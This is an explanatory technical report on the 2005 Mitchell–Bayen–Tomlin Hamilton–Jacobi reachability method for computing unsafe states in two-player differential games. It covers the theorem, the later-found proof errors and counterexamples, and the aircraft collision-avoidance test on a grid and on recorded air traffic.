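# The 2005 Hamilton–Jacobi method of Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin for computing unsafe states

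## The problem: finding every state from which a collision can be forced

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a mathematical method for finding the situations in which a controller can no longer keep a moving system out of danger. The standard example is a pair of aircraft at cruising altitude, which air traffic controllers in the United States must keep more than five nautical miles apart. If two aircraft are somewhat farther apart than that but closing fast, and one turns the wrong way, the other may have no manoeuvre that preserves the required distance. The method finds all such situations in advance, for every relative position and heading, assuming the other aircraft does whatever is worst.

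Engineers usually start checking a design with simulation. Each simulation follows one trajectory, from one starting position and with one sequence of turns, so even a few million simulations can miss an isolated dangerous case. A reachable set covers all trajectories at once. The region around an aircraft that a second aircraft must not enter stretches many miles ahead and hardly at all behind, because aircraft always move forward.

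This report describes the version of the method in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005). In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) call it the canonical work. Ian Mitchell was then an assistant professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia. Alexandre Bayen had joined the civil engineering department at Berkeley a few months earlier. Claire Tomlin was an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford, where Mitchell and Bayen had earned their doctorates.

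Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin's main contribution, and the part they presented as new in theory, was a proof that the solution of a certain partial differential equation is zero or negative at exactly the unsafe states. They also gave an algorithm that approximates this solution on a grid, released MATLAB code for it on the web, and tested it on a pursuit game whose exact answer was already known from theory. Tomlin and Mitchell had each worked on earlier equations for the same purpose. One had solutions that could jump, which made them hard to compute accurately. Another worked well on a computer but turned out to be unsound for some nonconvex problems.

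### The system, the players and the target

The state x is a list of n numbers that describes the system at one moment. For two aircraft at the same altitude three numbers are enough, because only relative motion matters: how far ahead of the first aircraft the second one is, how far to the side, and the angle between their headings. The state moves according to a differential equation,

dx/dt = f(x, a, b),

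where a is the input of player I and b the input of player II. Player I, the evader, tries to keep the system out of trouble. Player II, the pursuer, tries to bring trouble about. In the aircraft case a and b are the two turn rates, each within fixed limits. Player II need not be a pilot at all, since b can also stand for wind or for a quantity in the model that nobody knows exactly. A game of this kind, in which two players steer one system in continuous time, is a differential game. Rufus Isaacs founded the theory while studying military pursuit problems, and the 2005 method descends from that work.

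Time runs from a negative start t up to 0, so the game lasts τ = −t. The inputs may change abruptly, but f must be bounded, uniformly continuous, and Lipschitz in x, so the velocities at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Under these conditions, a starting state and a pair of input signals determine exactly one trajectory.

The states to be avoided form the target set. (The name is player II's view of the matter.) A function g describes it:

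G₀ = { x : g(x) ≤ 0 }.

For the aircraft, g can be the horizontal distance between them minus five miles. It is negative when they are too close, zero at exactly five miles and positive beyond that. Because g does not depend on relative heading, the target set is a cylinder in the three-dimensional state space.

The object of the whole exercise is the backward reachable set, which contains every state from which player II can force the system into the target set within time τ. In symbols,

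G(τ) = { x : there is a strategy γ such that, for every input a(·), there is a time s in [t, 0] with ξ(s) in G₀ },

where ξ is the trajectory that starts at x and results from a(·) and player II's response γ[a](·). The order of the phrases matters. One strategy must work against everything player I might do, but the moment of collision may differ from case to case.

Terminology has changed since 2005. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, use "backward reachable set" only for the states from which the system can be in the target at exactly time 0, and call the set defined above a backward reachable tube. Safety analysis should use the tube, because if only time 0 counted, a state would be classed as safe even if player I flew through the target set and left it before time 0.

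### Why the computation runs backwards

One could also work forwards, from the states where the system may start to the states it can reach. Both directions give correct answers when there are no inputs or when every input is chosen to cause a collision. Mitchell proved in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that when a controller chooses the input to stay safe, the backward tube still determines whether a collision can be forced, but the forward tube gives no information about it.

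In his example, a point moves to the right at unit speed and can steer up or down at unit speed or less. It starts somewhere between 0 and 2 on the horizontal axis, and an obstacle extends from 5 to 7. If the obstacle reaches 2 units above and below the centre line, the backward tube consists of the obstacle and a triangle in front of it, with its tip at 3. A point inside the triangle hits the obstacle before it can climb or dive far enough to avoid it. All the starting states lie to the left of the tip, so they are safe. If the obstacle reaches 4 units each way, the tip moves back to 1, and some starting states fall inside the triangle and are unsafe.

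A state is in the forward tube if, for every input, some trajectory from the starting region visits it. This tube is also a triangle attached to a rectangle, but its length depends on the height of the starting region, not on the obstacle. If the starting region extends 2 units up and down and the obstacle is the tall one, the tube stops at 4 and never touches the obstacle, although some starting states cannot avoid a collision. If the region extends 4 units up and down and the obstacle is the short one, the tube reaches 6 and overlaps the obstacle, although every starting state is safe. The forward tube gives the wrong answer in both cases because its definition fixes the input first and then looks for a suitable starting state, whereas a real controller chooses the input once the state is known.

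Working backwards amplifies small numerical errors in systems with strong contraction. Neighbouring trajectories in these systems draw together as time passes, so they spread apart when traced back, and the errors grow with them. Mitchell notes that forward methods do best in these same systems.

### From a yes-or-no question to a number

Whether player II can force a collision is a yes-or-no question, and game theorists call a contest over such a question a game of kind. It becomes much easier to compute once one asks how close player II can bring the system to the target, which makes it a game of degree. The payoff of a trajectory is the smallest value that g takes along it. Player I wants this number large and player II wants it small. The value function records the result of best play from each state and starting time:

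φ(x, t) = inf over γ, sup over a(·), of the minimum of g(ξ(s)) for s in [t, 0].

"Inf" and "sup" are the minimum and maximum, or the limits that the players can approach when no single choice attains them. For the aircraft, φ = 3 means that under best play the closest approach is eight miles, and φ = −1 means that it is four. The unsafe states are then those with φ ≤ 0, the zero sublevel set of φ. (On the boundary, where φ is exactly zero, this needs a condition that the 2005 theorem lacked and Hirsch and colleagues supply.)

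Storing a set as the sublevel set of a function φ lets the set take any shape, including one that splits into pieces or merges again. A controller can also use the value of φ to measure how far a safe state is from the unsafe set, and the slope of φ to find which input increases that margin fastest.

The value at one state and time constrains the values at nearby states a moment later. As that moment shrinks to zero, the constraint becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. But φ usually has kinks, where it has no slope to put into the equation. In the example of the moving point, the best course is to climb when the point is above the centre line and to dive when it is below, and on the line the two are equally good. Near the line, the payoff of each course varies smoothly, but φ is the larger of the two payoffs, so it has a kink where they cross.

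Many different functions can satisfy such an equation wherever they are smooth, so a solution must also meet a condition at its creases. Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions supplied one in the early 1980s when they defined the viscosity solution. At a crease, their definition uses the slopes of smooth functions that touch φ from above or below. Functions that touch from above must satisfy the equation as an inequality in one direction, and those that touch from below must satisfy the opposite inequality. Under broad conditions, exactly one function meets these requirements everywhere, and for differential games it is the value function. The name comes from an older technique of adding a small smoothing term to the equation, like the viscosity of a fluid, and letting it shrink to zero.

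### What each player knows

The definition of G(τ) gives player II a strategy and player I only an input. Mitchell and colleagues considered four arrangements before choosing this one. In open-loop play, both players commit to their inputs at the start and see nothing afterwards. Under state feedback, each player responds to the current state. A nonanticipative strategy also lets player II see player I's input up to and including the present. An anticipative strategy would let player II see player I's future inputs as well.

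A strategy γ is nonanticipative if, whenever two inputs a(·) and â(·) agree from t up to some time s, the responses γ[a] and γ[â] also agree up to s. Player II therefore cannot react to a difference before it appears. Player I has some compensation, because player II must declare the strategy first, and player I can then work out the response to any input before choosing one.

Real flight controllers use state feedback, so open-loop play is a poor model of them, and an opponent who sees the future is too strong. State feedback for both sides would match real controllers best, but it is not easy to turn into a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin therefore used the nonanticipative pattern in a form that errs on the side of safety. The value of the game under this pattern never exceeds the value under state feedback, so the unsafe set can be too large but not too small.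 A set that is too large limits an aircraft's freedom to manoeuvre, while the aircraft may collide if the set is too small.

How much the advantage matters depends on the system. Suppose dx/dt = |a − b|, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and player I wants x to grow. Player II can keep x constant by copying a if it sees a first, but if it must commit first, its best choice is b = ½, and x then grows at rate ½. In many systems, however, a and b enter f through separate terms, and the advantage disappears. Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Lab explains in its notes on the method that the best inputs are then the same as under state feedback. The two-aircraft game is of this kind, so giving player II the advantage as a precaution does not change the result in the paper's own example.

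*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives the disturbance the same instantaneous advantage. According to Bansal and colleagues, this makes sense even for wind, which does not react to the pilot, because one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the control chosen, and a guarantee has to cover it.

The main drawback appears when b stands for something constant. Suppose an aircraft's exact speed is unknown, but it lies in some range and does not change during the encounter. In the game, player II can still switch the speed between the ends of that range at every instant, in whatever way hurts player I most. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this may be "excessively pessimistic" for parameters that are fixed or change slowly.

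The model can also err in the other direction, by counting unsafe states as safe. *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems* points out that Hamilton–Jacobi methods assume the controller observes the state continuously and can change its input instantly. A digital controller that measures the state only at intervals is weaker, and may fail to avoid a collision where the controller in the game would succeed.

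### The alternatives in 2005

Several other ways of computing reachable sets existed, and some of them did things that the new method could not.

Most forward methods followed the system's trajectories and enclosed them in simple shapes. Tools such as CheckMate, HyTech and Coho used polyhedra and guaranteed that the enclosure was large enough, but they could not handle two opposed players. Methods based on ellipsoids could, if the dynamics were linear. Forward methods were expected to scale better than grid methods, because a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The 2005 code ran well in up to three dimensions and slowly in four or five. Mitchell and colleagues knew of no published forward analysis beyond six dimensions, so the expected advantage was still largely untested. Not long afterwards, Mitchell's comparison of forward and backward methods cited forward results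 for systems with hundreds of dimensions, while grid methods had not got much beyond four.

The method most similar to the new one computed, for each state, the time that player II needs to force the system into the target when player I delays as long as possible. This minimum time to reach satisfies a Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation without a time variable, and the states with a value of τ or less form the backward reachable set. However, the function can jump. For the moving point and the short obstacle, a state just inside the tip of the triangle hits after two units of time and a state just outside never hits, so the value jumps from 2 to infinity exactly on the boundary of the set. The same happens with aircraft, which cannot stop or reverse. Near a jump, it is hard to locate the boundary numerically even to within one grid cell, and halving the cell width in three dimensions multiplies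 the running time by at least eight. The 2005 value function passes through zero continuously, so a program can locate the boundary between grid points. The minimum time is also the same everywhere outside the set, so it cannot show that a safe system is drifting towards the edge. Dropping the time variable saves little in practice, because the iterations needed to solve the equation require about as much computation.

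Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin had set out in a 1991 book, studies the states from which a system can remain within given constraints. It was the most general of the approaches, handling state constraints directly, as well as some discontinuous dynamics. Its numerical schemes could guarantee that any error would be in a chosen direction. However, they recorded only whether each grid point was in the set, so they could locate the boundary no more precisely than the grid spacing, and again they gave no information about states outside the set.

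The 2005 theorem describes the exact solution, but the program only approximates it as accurately as it can. The error may have either sign, so the grid can label an unsafe state safe even though the game is set up to favour player II. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) made the same complaint about standard grid solvers in *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Value Functions*. For discrete-time systems with no adversary, they compute a lower and an upper bound on the value throughout each cell. A positive lower bound proves the whole cell safe, an upper bound of zero or less proves it unsafe, and the algorithm splits undecided cells.

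The minimum-time, viability and time-dependent formulations are equivalent in theory (Mitchell, 2007, *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*), so the choice between them was about computation. This choice did not divide the field into camps, and Bayen later wrote *Viability Theory* (2011) with Aubin and Patrick Saint-Pierre.

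## The theorem, its proof and the errors found later

The theorem reduces the search for unsafe states to one equation. Let φ be the viscosity solution of

∂φ/∂t + min[0, H(x, ∇φ)] = 0 for t < 0, with φ(x, 0) = g(x),

where

H(x, p) = max over a, min over b, of p · f(x, a, b).

Then the backward reachable set is G(τ) = { x : φ(x, t) ≤ 0 }, with t = −τ.

The condition φ(x, 0) = g(x) describes a game of zero length, in which the only unsafe states are those already in the target. The computation then works backwards to longer games. The vector p = ∇φ contains the slope of φ in each state variable, and its product with the velocity f is the rate at which φ changes along the motion. The Hamiltonian H is this rate when player I picks the input that raises φ most and player II picks the input that lowers it most. The minimum over b is inside the maximum over a because player II sees a before choosing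 b. Finding H is a much smaller problem than solving the game because it involves single values of a and b rather than whole input signals.

When the game becomes longer by a small amount dt, φ changes by dt · min[0, H], so it never rises. The definition of the set requires this, because a pursuer who can force a collision within two minutes can also force one within three. The value of φ falls where H is negative, because player II can bring the system closer to the target, and stays the same where H is positive, because the motion favours player I.

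The theorem assumes that g is bounded and Lipschitz. The solution φ then has both properties too, so it cannot jump.

### A point on a line

For example, suppose a point moves along a line with dx/dt = a + b, and the target is |x| ≤ 1. The natural choice for g is |x| − 1, which grows without limit, so one has to cap it at some value, say 10. The cap changes φ only far from the target.

Suppose first that |a| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 2. Player I can add at most |p| to the rate of change and player II can subtract 2|p|, so H = −|p|. Player II can close in at a net speed of 1, and the solution is

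φ(x, t) = max(|x| − |t|, 0) − 1.

It is zero or negative where |x| ≤ 1 + |t|. After three units of time, the unsafe set extends from −4 to 4.

The simpler formula |x| − 1 − |t| would give the same set, and it satisfies the equation everywhere except at its crease, x = 0. But it cannot be the value of the game, because at the crease it falls below −1, the minimum of g. The viscosity condition excludes it. A smooth function can touch it from below at the crease with slope 0 in x and slope 1 in t. The left side of the equation is then 1, but the condition requires it to be 0 or less for functions that touch from below.

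Exchanging the players' strengths, so that |a| ≤ 2 and |b| ≤ 1, gives H = |p|. This is never negative, so min[0, H] is 0 and φ remains equal to g. The unsafe set is |x| ≤ 1 however long the game lasts, because player I can keep the state out of the target from any starting point outside it.

Without the "min with 0", the solution in this case would be |x| − 1 + |t|, and the supposed unsafe set would be |x| ≤ 1 − |t|. This set would shrink as the game got longer and vanish once the game lasted more than one unit of time. The equation without the minimum describes the game scored only at time 0, and player I can drive a point that starts at 0.5 out of the target by that time.

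### Two earlier versions

The two earlier equations prevented this shrinkage in other ways. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (2000), Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry took the minimum of H and 0 only at states where φ was zero or negative, and used H alone elsewhere. In the example with the stronger player I, φ then stays at |x| − 1 inside the target but rises to |x| − 1 + |t| outside it. This creates a jump of height |t| at the edge of the target, where a program needs to locate the boundary. A program from this period became unstable after a few dozen time steps, and rounded off sharp corners even before that.

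That report on the program comes from *Level Set Methods for Computation in Hybrid Systems*, also from 2000, in which Mitchell and Tomlin moved the minimum out of the equation. They solved ∂φ/∂t + H = 0 and then took, for each state, the smallest value of φ at any time between t and 0. This gives the right answer for the point on the line. They also offered a proof that the two versions agree, but it treated each state separately until the boundary reached it, even though the solution at one state depends on its neighbours, where the minimum with 0 may already have had an effect.

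This version turned out to be unsound for some nonconvex problems. It can fail, for example, when the time of collision depends on what player I does. The procedure classes a state as unsafe only if there is a single duration after which player II can have the system in the target, whatever player I does. Suppose a point starts at −2 and moves right at a speed between 1 and 2 that player I chooses, and the target is |x| ≤ 0.1. The point must enter the target within two units of time, but for any one moment, player I can choose a speed that puts it outside the target at that moment. The procedure therefore classes the state as safe, although a collision is certain. If the minimum is instead taken inside the equation, at every state and every time, the moment of collision may depend on what player I does, and φ remains continuous.

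### The freezing input

In 1984, Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis proved that the value of a differential game is the viscosity solution of its Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to apply this result to a game scored only by its final state, but such a score can miss a collision that happens earlier. They therefore changed the system so that a collision at any time would still show in the final state.

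They gave player II an additional input c, between 0 and 1, and let the system move according to

dx/dt = c · f(x, a, b).

When c = 1 the system moves as before, and when c = 0 it stops. Once a trajectory has entered the target, player II can set c to 0 and hold the system there until time 0. A real pursuer can't stop the system this way, and c is used only in the proof.

The brake also explains why the theorem's equation contains min[0, H]. In the game with a brake, player II chooses both b and c to minimise c p · f. The best c is 1 if p · f is negative and 0 if it is positive, so minimising over c gives min[0, p · f]. Optimising over b and then a gives min[0, H], so the theorem's equation is the usual equation for the final-time game with a brake.

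The next step is to show that the brake does not let player II reach any new states. The proof uses a pseudo-time,

σ(s) = t + the integral of c from t to s,

which runs at the rate c and stands still while the system does. At time s, the braked system is where the original system would be at time σ(s), if one shifts the inputs in time to match. A driver who brakes still follows the same road. The technical difficulty is that σ has no true inverse, because all the moments of a stop share one pseudo-time. Mitchell and colleagues construct a substitute as a limit of smooth increasing functions. They then use the Lipschitz condition on f to show that the distance between the two trajectories, which is zero at the start, remains zero. The braked system therefore visits some or all of the states on the original trajectory, and no others.

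The remaining step is Lemma 8, which links the value of the braked game to the unsafe set. Its proof has two cases, each an attempt to derive a contradiction from an assumed mismatch.

In case 1, player II can force a collision from x, but φ(x, t) is positive. Player II follows the strategy that forces the collision and brakes as soon as the system is in the target. The final score is then zero or less whatever player I does, so φ cannot be positive.

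In case 2, player II cannot force a collision from x, but φ(x, t) ≤ 0. Against any strategy for the braked game, with its brake ignored, player I has some input that keeps the system out of the target the whole time. Along that trajectory g is continuous and positive, so it stays above some ε > 0, and the final score exceeds ε wherever player II brakes. But φ ≤ 0 means that player II has strategies that keep the final score arbitrarily close to zero, or below it. Mitchell and colleagues choose one that keeps the score below ε and conclude that this is a contradiction.

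### A circular step

The conclusion does not follow, because ε depends on the strategy, and the strategy must be chosen using ε. If player II switches to a better strategy, the margin may shrink as well, and this can repeat forever without producing a contradiction.

André Platzer, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon, found the mistake. In *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015), he calls it a "cyclic quantifier dependency" and notes that the authors had confirmed it. In a footnote to *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution* (2020), Mitchell acknowledges that it breaks the proof and thanks Platzer. He adds that the older version of the lemma in his doctoral thesis, *Application of Level Set Methods to Control and Reachability Problems* (2002), works. That version makes a slightly weaker claim, with a strict inequality. If φ is strictly negative, say −0.1,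 then some strategy keeps the final score below −0.05 against every input, and the argument needs no margin that depends on the strategy.

The states where φ is exactly zero remain undecided. Platzer explains that a value of zero means only that each player can bring the score as close to zero as desired. Player II may or may not have one strategy that always brings the score to zero or below.

Margellos and Lygeros (2009) took the same step in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, which adopted the freezing input for games in which one player must reach a set while avoiding another. In one proof, they go directly from an infimum of at most zero to a strategy that achieves it.

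### A missing condition

A theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong, but in July 2026 Hirsch and colleagues, with Tomlin among them, showed that this one is false as stated. Their counterexample is a point in the plane that moves according to

dx₁/dt = a + b, dx₂/dt = 1.

Player I may choose any a between −1 and 1, while player II can choose only b = −1 or b = +1. The target is the origin, with g(x) = 1 − exp(−|x|²). The point starts at (0, t), moves upwards at unit speed and reaches the height of the origin at time 0. Player II wins only if x₁ is exactly 0 at that moment.

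The two players' sideways pushes cancel in the Hamiltonian, which leaves H = p₂. The solution of the equation is zero at the starting state, so by the 2005 theorem player II can force a collision. Player II can come very close by switching rapidly between −1 and +1, which imitates any push in between and so nearly cancels player I's push. Faster switching makes the final error smaller, and its infimum is zero.

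But player I can always escape. Player I knows player II's strategy in advance, including the response to a = 0. That response consists entirely of −1s and +1s, so x₁ must differ from 0 at some moment s₀, even if only slightly. If x₁ is positive at s₀, player I plays a = 0 until s₀ and a = +1 afterwards. Player II cannot anticipate the change, so the point is in the same place at s₀ as it would be if a stayed at 0. From then on a + b is either 0 or 2, so x₁ can never return to 0. If x₁ is negative at s₀, player I plays a = −1 afterwards instead.

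If player II could choose any b between −1 and 1, it would play b = −a and hit the origin exactly. The missing condition is therefore that, for every state x and every a, the velocities player II can produce must form a convex set, which is a set that contains every point between any two of its members. In the counterexample, the sideways velocities for a = 0 are −1 and +1, with nothing in between.

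The corrected theorem applies to any bounded, continuous score J of a whole trajectory, where J ≤ 0 means that player I has failed. In collision avoidance, for example, J is the smallest value of g along the trajectory. Under the convexity condition, player II can force a failure from exactly those states where the value of the game is zero or negative.

To prove this, Hirsch and colleagues need a strategy for player II that attains the infimum. They replace strategies with plans, which assign a trajectory to each input of player I. If the velocity sets are convex, then for any fixed a, a limit of possible trajectories is also a possible trajectory. The set of nonanticipative plans is then compact, and some plan in it minimizes the worst score that a plan can receive. They turn this plan back into a strategy with a fixed rule for choosing among the values of b that produce the required velocity.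 In the counterexample, the trajectories converge to the straight path along x₁ = 0 as the switching gets faster, but no permitted input produces that path.

Hirsch and colleagues found another mistake in theorems about reaching a goal, including one in a 2015 paper that Fisac and Tomlin had co-written. In the counterexample, player I tries to reach the origin in the same system, and both inputs can take any value from −1 to 1. Player II observes which way player I begins to push, then pushes the same way at full strength until the end. Player I can cancel this push from any later moment but cannot undo the displacement so far. Player I can make that displacement as small as it likes, so the value is zero, yet it never reaches the goal. The remedy is to treat goals as open sets and obstacles as closed ones. The counterexample also disproves a stronger lemma that Platzer had proposed to settle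 the case of value zero.

### How much the errors matter

For collision avoidance, the errors affect only states where φ is exactly zero. A positive φ still guarantees that player II cannot force a collision, as the first half of the 2026 proof shows. Against any strategy γ of player II, the best score that player I can approach is at least φ, because φ is the infimum over all strategies. If φ is positive, some input a* therefore achieves a positive score, so the trajectory never touches the target. This argument does not need convexity.

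The 2005 theorem can therefore class a safe state as unsafe, but not the reverse. It does so for almost the whole set in the counterexample. Because the target is a single point and g is never negative, φ is zero along the entire segment from (0, t) to the origin, although only the origin is unsafe. If the target were a disc around the origin, however small, player II could switch fast enough to hit it from (0, t), and φ would be negative there. When g is negative inside the target, the states with φ = 0 usually form only the boundary of the unsafe set, and the error from computing on a grid is larger than the error from misclassifying them. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners should worry about this for now.

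The convexity condition holds whenever b enters the dynamics linearly and ranges over a convex set. The two-aircraft model meets it because the pursuer's turn rate enters linearly and can take any value in an interval. The condition would fail if the pursuer could only turn hard left or hard right.

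## The test case: two aircraft and an hour of recorded traffic

In 1972, A. W. Merz solved what he called the game of two identical cars. A pursuer and an evader move in two dimensions at the same constant speed, and each controls only how sharply it turns. The pursuer wins if it comes within a fixed distance of the evader. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin used this game to measure the accuracy of their program. They then entered the speeds and turn rates of real flights and looked for conflicts in recorded air traffic.

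### The equations of the game

Put the evader at the origin, facing along the x₁ axis. The three state variables are then the pursuer's distance ahead, x₁, its distance to the left, x₂, and its heading relative to the evader's, x₃. With speeds v_e and v_p and turn rates a and b, where positive means left, the motion is

dx₁/dt = −v_e + v_p cos x₃ + a x₂

dx₂/dt = v_p sin x₃ − a x₁

dx₃/dt = b − a.

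The term −v_e comes from the evader's forward flight, which makes everything else appear to move backwards. The terms with cos x₃ and sin x₃ are the components of the pursuer's velocity. When the evader turns left, everything else appears to swing to the right around it, which accounts for the terms a x₂ and −a x₁.

To find the Hamiltonian, multiply each rate by the matching slope of φ and collect the terms that contain a and b:

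p · f = p₁(v_p cos x₃ − v_e) + p₂ v_p sin x₃ + a(p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃) + b p₃.

The evader wants this sum to be large. Since a appears only as a multiple of the bracket, the best choice is a full left turn if the bracket is positive and a full right turn if it is negative. The pursuer wants the sum to be small, so it turns fully right if p₃ is positive and fully left if p₃ is negative. If the largest turn rates are α for the evader and β for the pursuer, the result is

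H = p₁(v_p cos x₃ − v_e) + p₂ v_p sin x₃ + α|p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − β|p₃|.

A gentle turn is never better than a turn at the maximum rate. But when the multiplier of a turn rate is zero, every turn rate is equally good at that instant, and in Merz's solution the pursuer flies straight for part of some chases.

At the start, φ equals g, and its slope points directly away from the evader. Both turning terms are then zero, because a turn does not change the distance between two aircraft at that instant. For an oncoming pursuer directly ahead, H is −(v_e + v_p), the full closing speed. For a pursuer directly behind with the same heading and speed, H is zero. The unsafe set therefore grows forwards and not backwards. The turn rates start to affect H once φ varies with relative heading.

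In Mitchell's 2020 benchmark article, time runs the other way and H has the opposite sign, but the printed equation still contains min[0, H]. The minimum should be a maximum, because with those signs a minimum would only let φ rise, and the unsafe set could never grow.

### The computation on a grid

In the accuracy test, the aircraft had to stay at least 5 units apart, flew at speed 5 and could turn at up to 1 radian per unit of time, so the tightest circle they could fly had a radius of 5 units. If a unit of distance is a nautical mile and the aircraft fly at 480 knots, a unit of time is 37.5 seconds and the maximum turn rate is about 1.5 degrees per second.

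*Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* (Mitchell, 2004) describes the procedure in detail. The grid extended from 6 units behind the evader to 20 ahead and 10 to either side, and covered all relative headings. One of the finer versions had 127 × 98 × 126 points, or about 1.6 million. At each point, the program first stored the distance between the aircraft minus 5, which is φ at time 0. It then repeated the same few operations for each step back in time.

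The program first estimated the slope of φ along each axis twice, once from the left and once from the right, with three neighbouring points on each side. Where φ is smooth, it combined several estimates into one with fifth-order accuracy, so halving the cell width reduces the error about 32-fold. Near a kink this combination would oscillate, so the program used whichever estimates oscillated least.

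At a kink in φ, the left and right slopes differ, but the program needs a single value of H. The Lax–Friedrichs formula evaluates H at the average of the two slopes and adds a correction proportional to their difference. The correction must be large enough to keep the computation stable, but it also smooths φ slightly, and too large a correction rounds off the sharp edges of the set.

The program then replaced any positive value of H with zero, as the theorem requires, and moved φ one step back in time using a Runge–Kutta method, which combines several trial steps into a more accurate one. The steps had to be short enough that information could not skip over grid cells, and Mitchell made them half the maximum length.

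Relative heading is periodic, so the grid wraps around in that direction. At the other edges, the program had to fill in values beyond the grid, and it made them slope away from zero to prevent a false boundary there.

With these numbers, the set stops growing after about 2.6 units of time, or a little over a minute and a half at 480 knots. A pursuer that cannot force a collision within that time can never force one. For the accuracy test, Mitchell ran the program to about 1.1 times the known stopping time, because an automatic test for the end of growth might have stopped the program at different times on different grids.

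Many level set programs also occasionally reset φ to the distance from the boundary, which keeps its slopes from becoming too steep or too shallow. Mitchell left this step out of the MATLAB runs. Resetting φ would have destroyed the meaning of its values away from the boundary, which a controller may need.

### The shape of the unsafe set

When the two aircraft have the same heading, the unsafe set is no larger than the target, because the evader can match the pursuer's turns to keep the distance constant. As the headings diverge, a bulge grows out of the target. At any one relative heading, the bulge's outline is half the target circle and two smooth curves that start at the ends of that half and meet at a sharp point.

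*Games of Two Identical Vehicles* (Mitchell, 2001) gives formulas for this point. For the head-on case and the numbers above, they put it about 17.8 miles ahead of the evader. Suppose the pursuer starts there and the evader turns right. The pursuer turns left through about 34 degrees to cut it off, then flies straight. The evader keeps turning until it has turned 146 degrees, when the pursuer is exactly five miles behind it on the same heading and can get no closer. The evader could equally well have turned left, which is why the two curves meet in a point.

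The set of unsafe states is not convex. Mitchell shows this in the 2020 article for aircraft that have a turning radius of 1 and must stay 0.5 apart. A pursuer 0.5 ahead on the same heading is in the set, and so is one 2.9 ahead on the opposite heading. One sixth of the way along the straight line between these two states, the pursuer is 0.9 ahead and the headings are 30 degrees apart, which is safe. A method that can store only convex shapes would have to count this safe state as unsafe.

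### How accurate the grid was

Merz had solved the game with the pursuer at the origin. Mitchell wrote out the missing steps of that solution and repeated the analysis with the evader at the origin, which gives a differently shaped set. In both cases he started at the edge of the target and followed best play backwards. Both turn rates are constant along each stretch of the chase, so the path has an exact formula.

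The sharp points are harder to compute because two different chases must begin at the same state. For each point, Mitchell had to solve a pair of trigonometric equations numerically, trying up to four combinations of manoeuvres until one gave a result that made physical sense. The solution is therefore not quite analytic, but a computer can evaluate it to nearly machine precision.

This produced 238,597 points that lie on the true boundary, where φ should be zero. Mitchell interpolated the computed φ at each point and counted any nonzero value as error. An error of 0.2 means the computed closest approach is off by a fifth of a mile.

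| Cells along the longest side | Cell width (miles) | Average error (miles) | Average error (share of a cell) | Largest error (miles) | Largest error (cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.013 | 2.5% | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.004 | 1.5% | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| 159 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 1.1% | 0.21 | 1.27 |

Mitchell and colleagues summarise the error as below 3% of a grid cell on average and about one cell at most. On finer grids, the average error shrinks faster than the cell width but the maximum shrinks more slowly, so the worst error spans more cells even though it is smaller in miles. Schemes of this kind are unlikely to do better than first-order accuracy near a kink, because the slope they estimate does not exist at the kink.

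The elaborate slope estimates were worth the extra computation. Simple first-order estimates gave an average error of nearly one cell and a maximum error of more than two, and they rounded off the sharp front edge of the bulge.

Because the error can have either sign, a cautious user could treat every state with φ below, say, 0.3 as unsafe. For the two identical aircraft, the measured errors would justify this margin except on the coarser grids. But Merz's exact solution applies only when both aircraft have the same speed and turn rates. For an airliner and a slower aircraft, there is no exact solution to compare with, so the user would have to assume that the errors are similar.

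### An hour over Oakland

Bayen, Santhanam, Mitchell and Tomlin presented the traffic test at a conference in 2003. Their data came from the Enhanced Traffic Management System, which recorded the flight plans and successive radar positions of aircraft across the United States. The sample covered the airspace of the Oakland control centre, which is responsible for northern California and Nevada.

They computed reachable sets in advance for a range of realistic speeds and turn rates. To check a pair of aircraft, they then only had to look up its relative position and heading in the right set. They checked each pair twice, swapping the roles of pursuer and evader, and classed the pair as a conflict if either aircraft was inside the other's set.

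One conflict was between a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco and a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles. The Anchorage flight entered the reachable set of the Philadelphia flight between two of the recorded positions. The controller told the Philadelphia flight to descend to 24,000 feet, and the two passed safely.

The method would have classified the situation as lost because its aircraft can only turn. A descent resolved the conflict, but the three-dimensional model does not include altitude. Entering the model's unsafe set therefore means only that turning may not be enough against a hostile pursuer, which is a much weaker warning than "unsafe" suggests. The example is also ambiguous as evidence because the descent began the flight's approach to San Francisco, so the controller might have ordered it at about that time anyway.

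In the 2005 paper, Mitchell and colleagues report that the method caught all potential conflicts in about 1,600 cases and gave three false alarms. Mitchell's slides from October 2004 give slightly different figures, which the 2007 slides repeat. They list 1,590 pairs in one hour, of which 1,555 had no conflict, 25 were detected conflicts and 2 were false alerts. These add up to 1,582, which leaves eight pairs unexplained.

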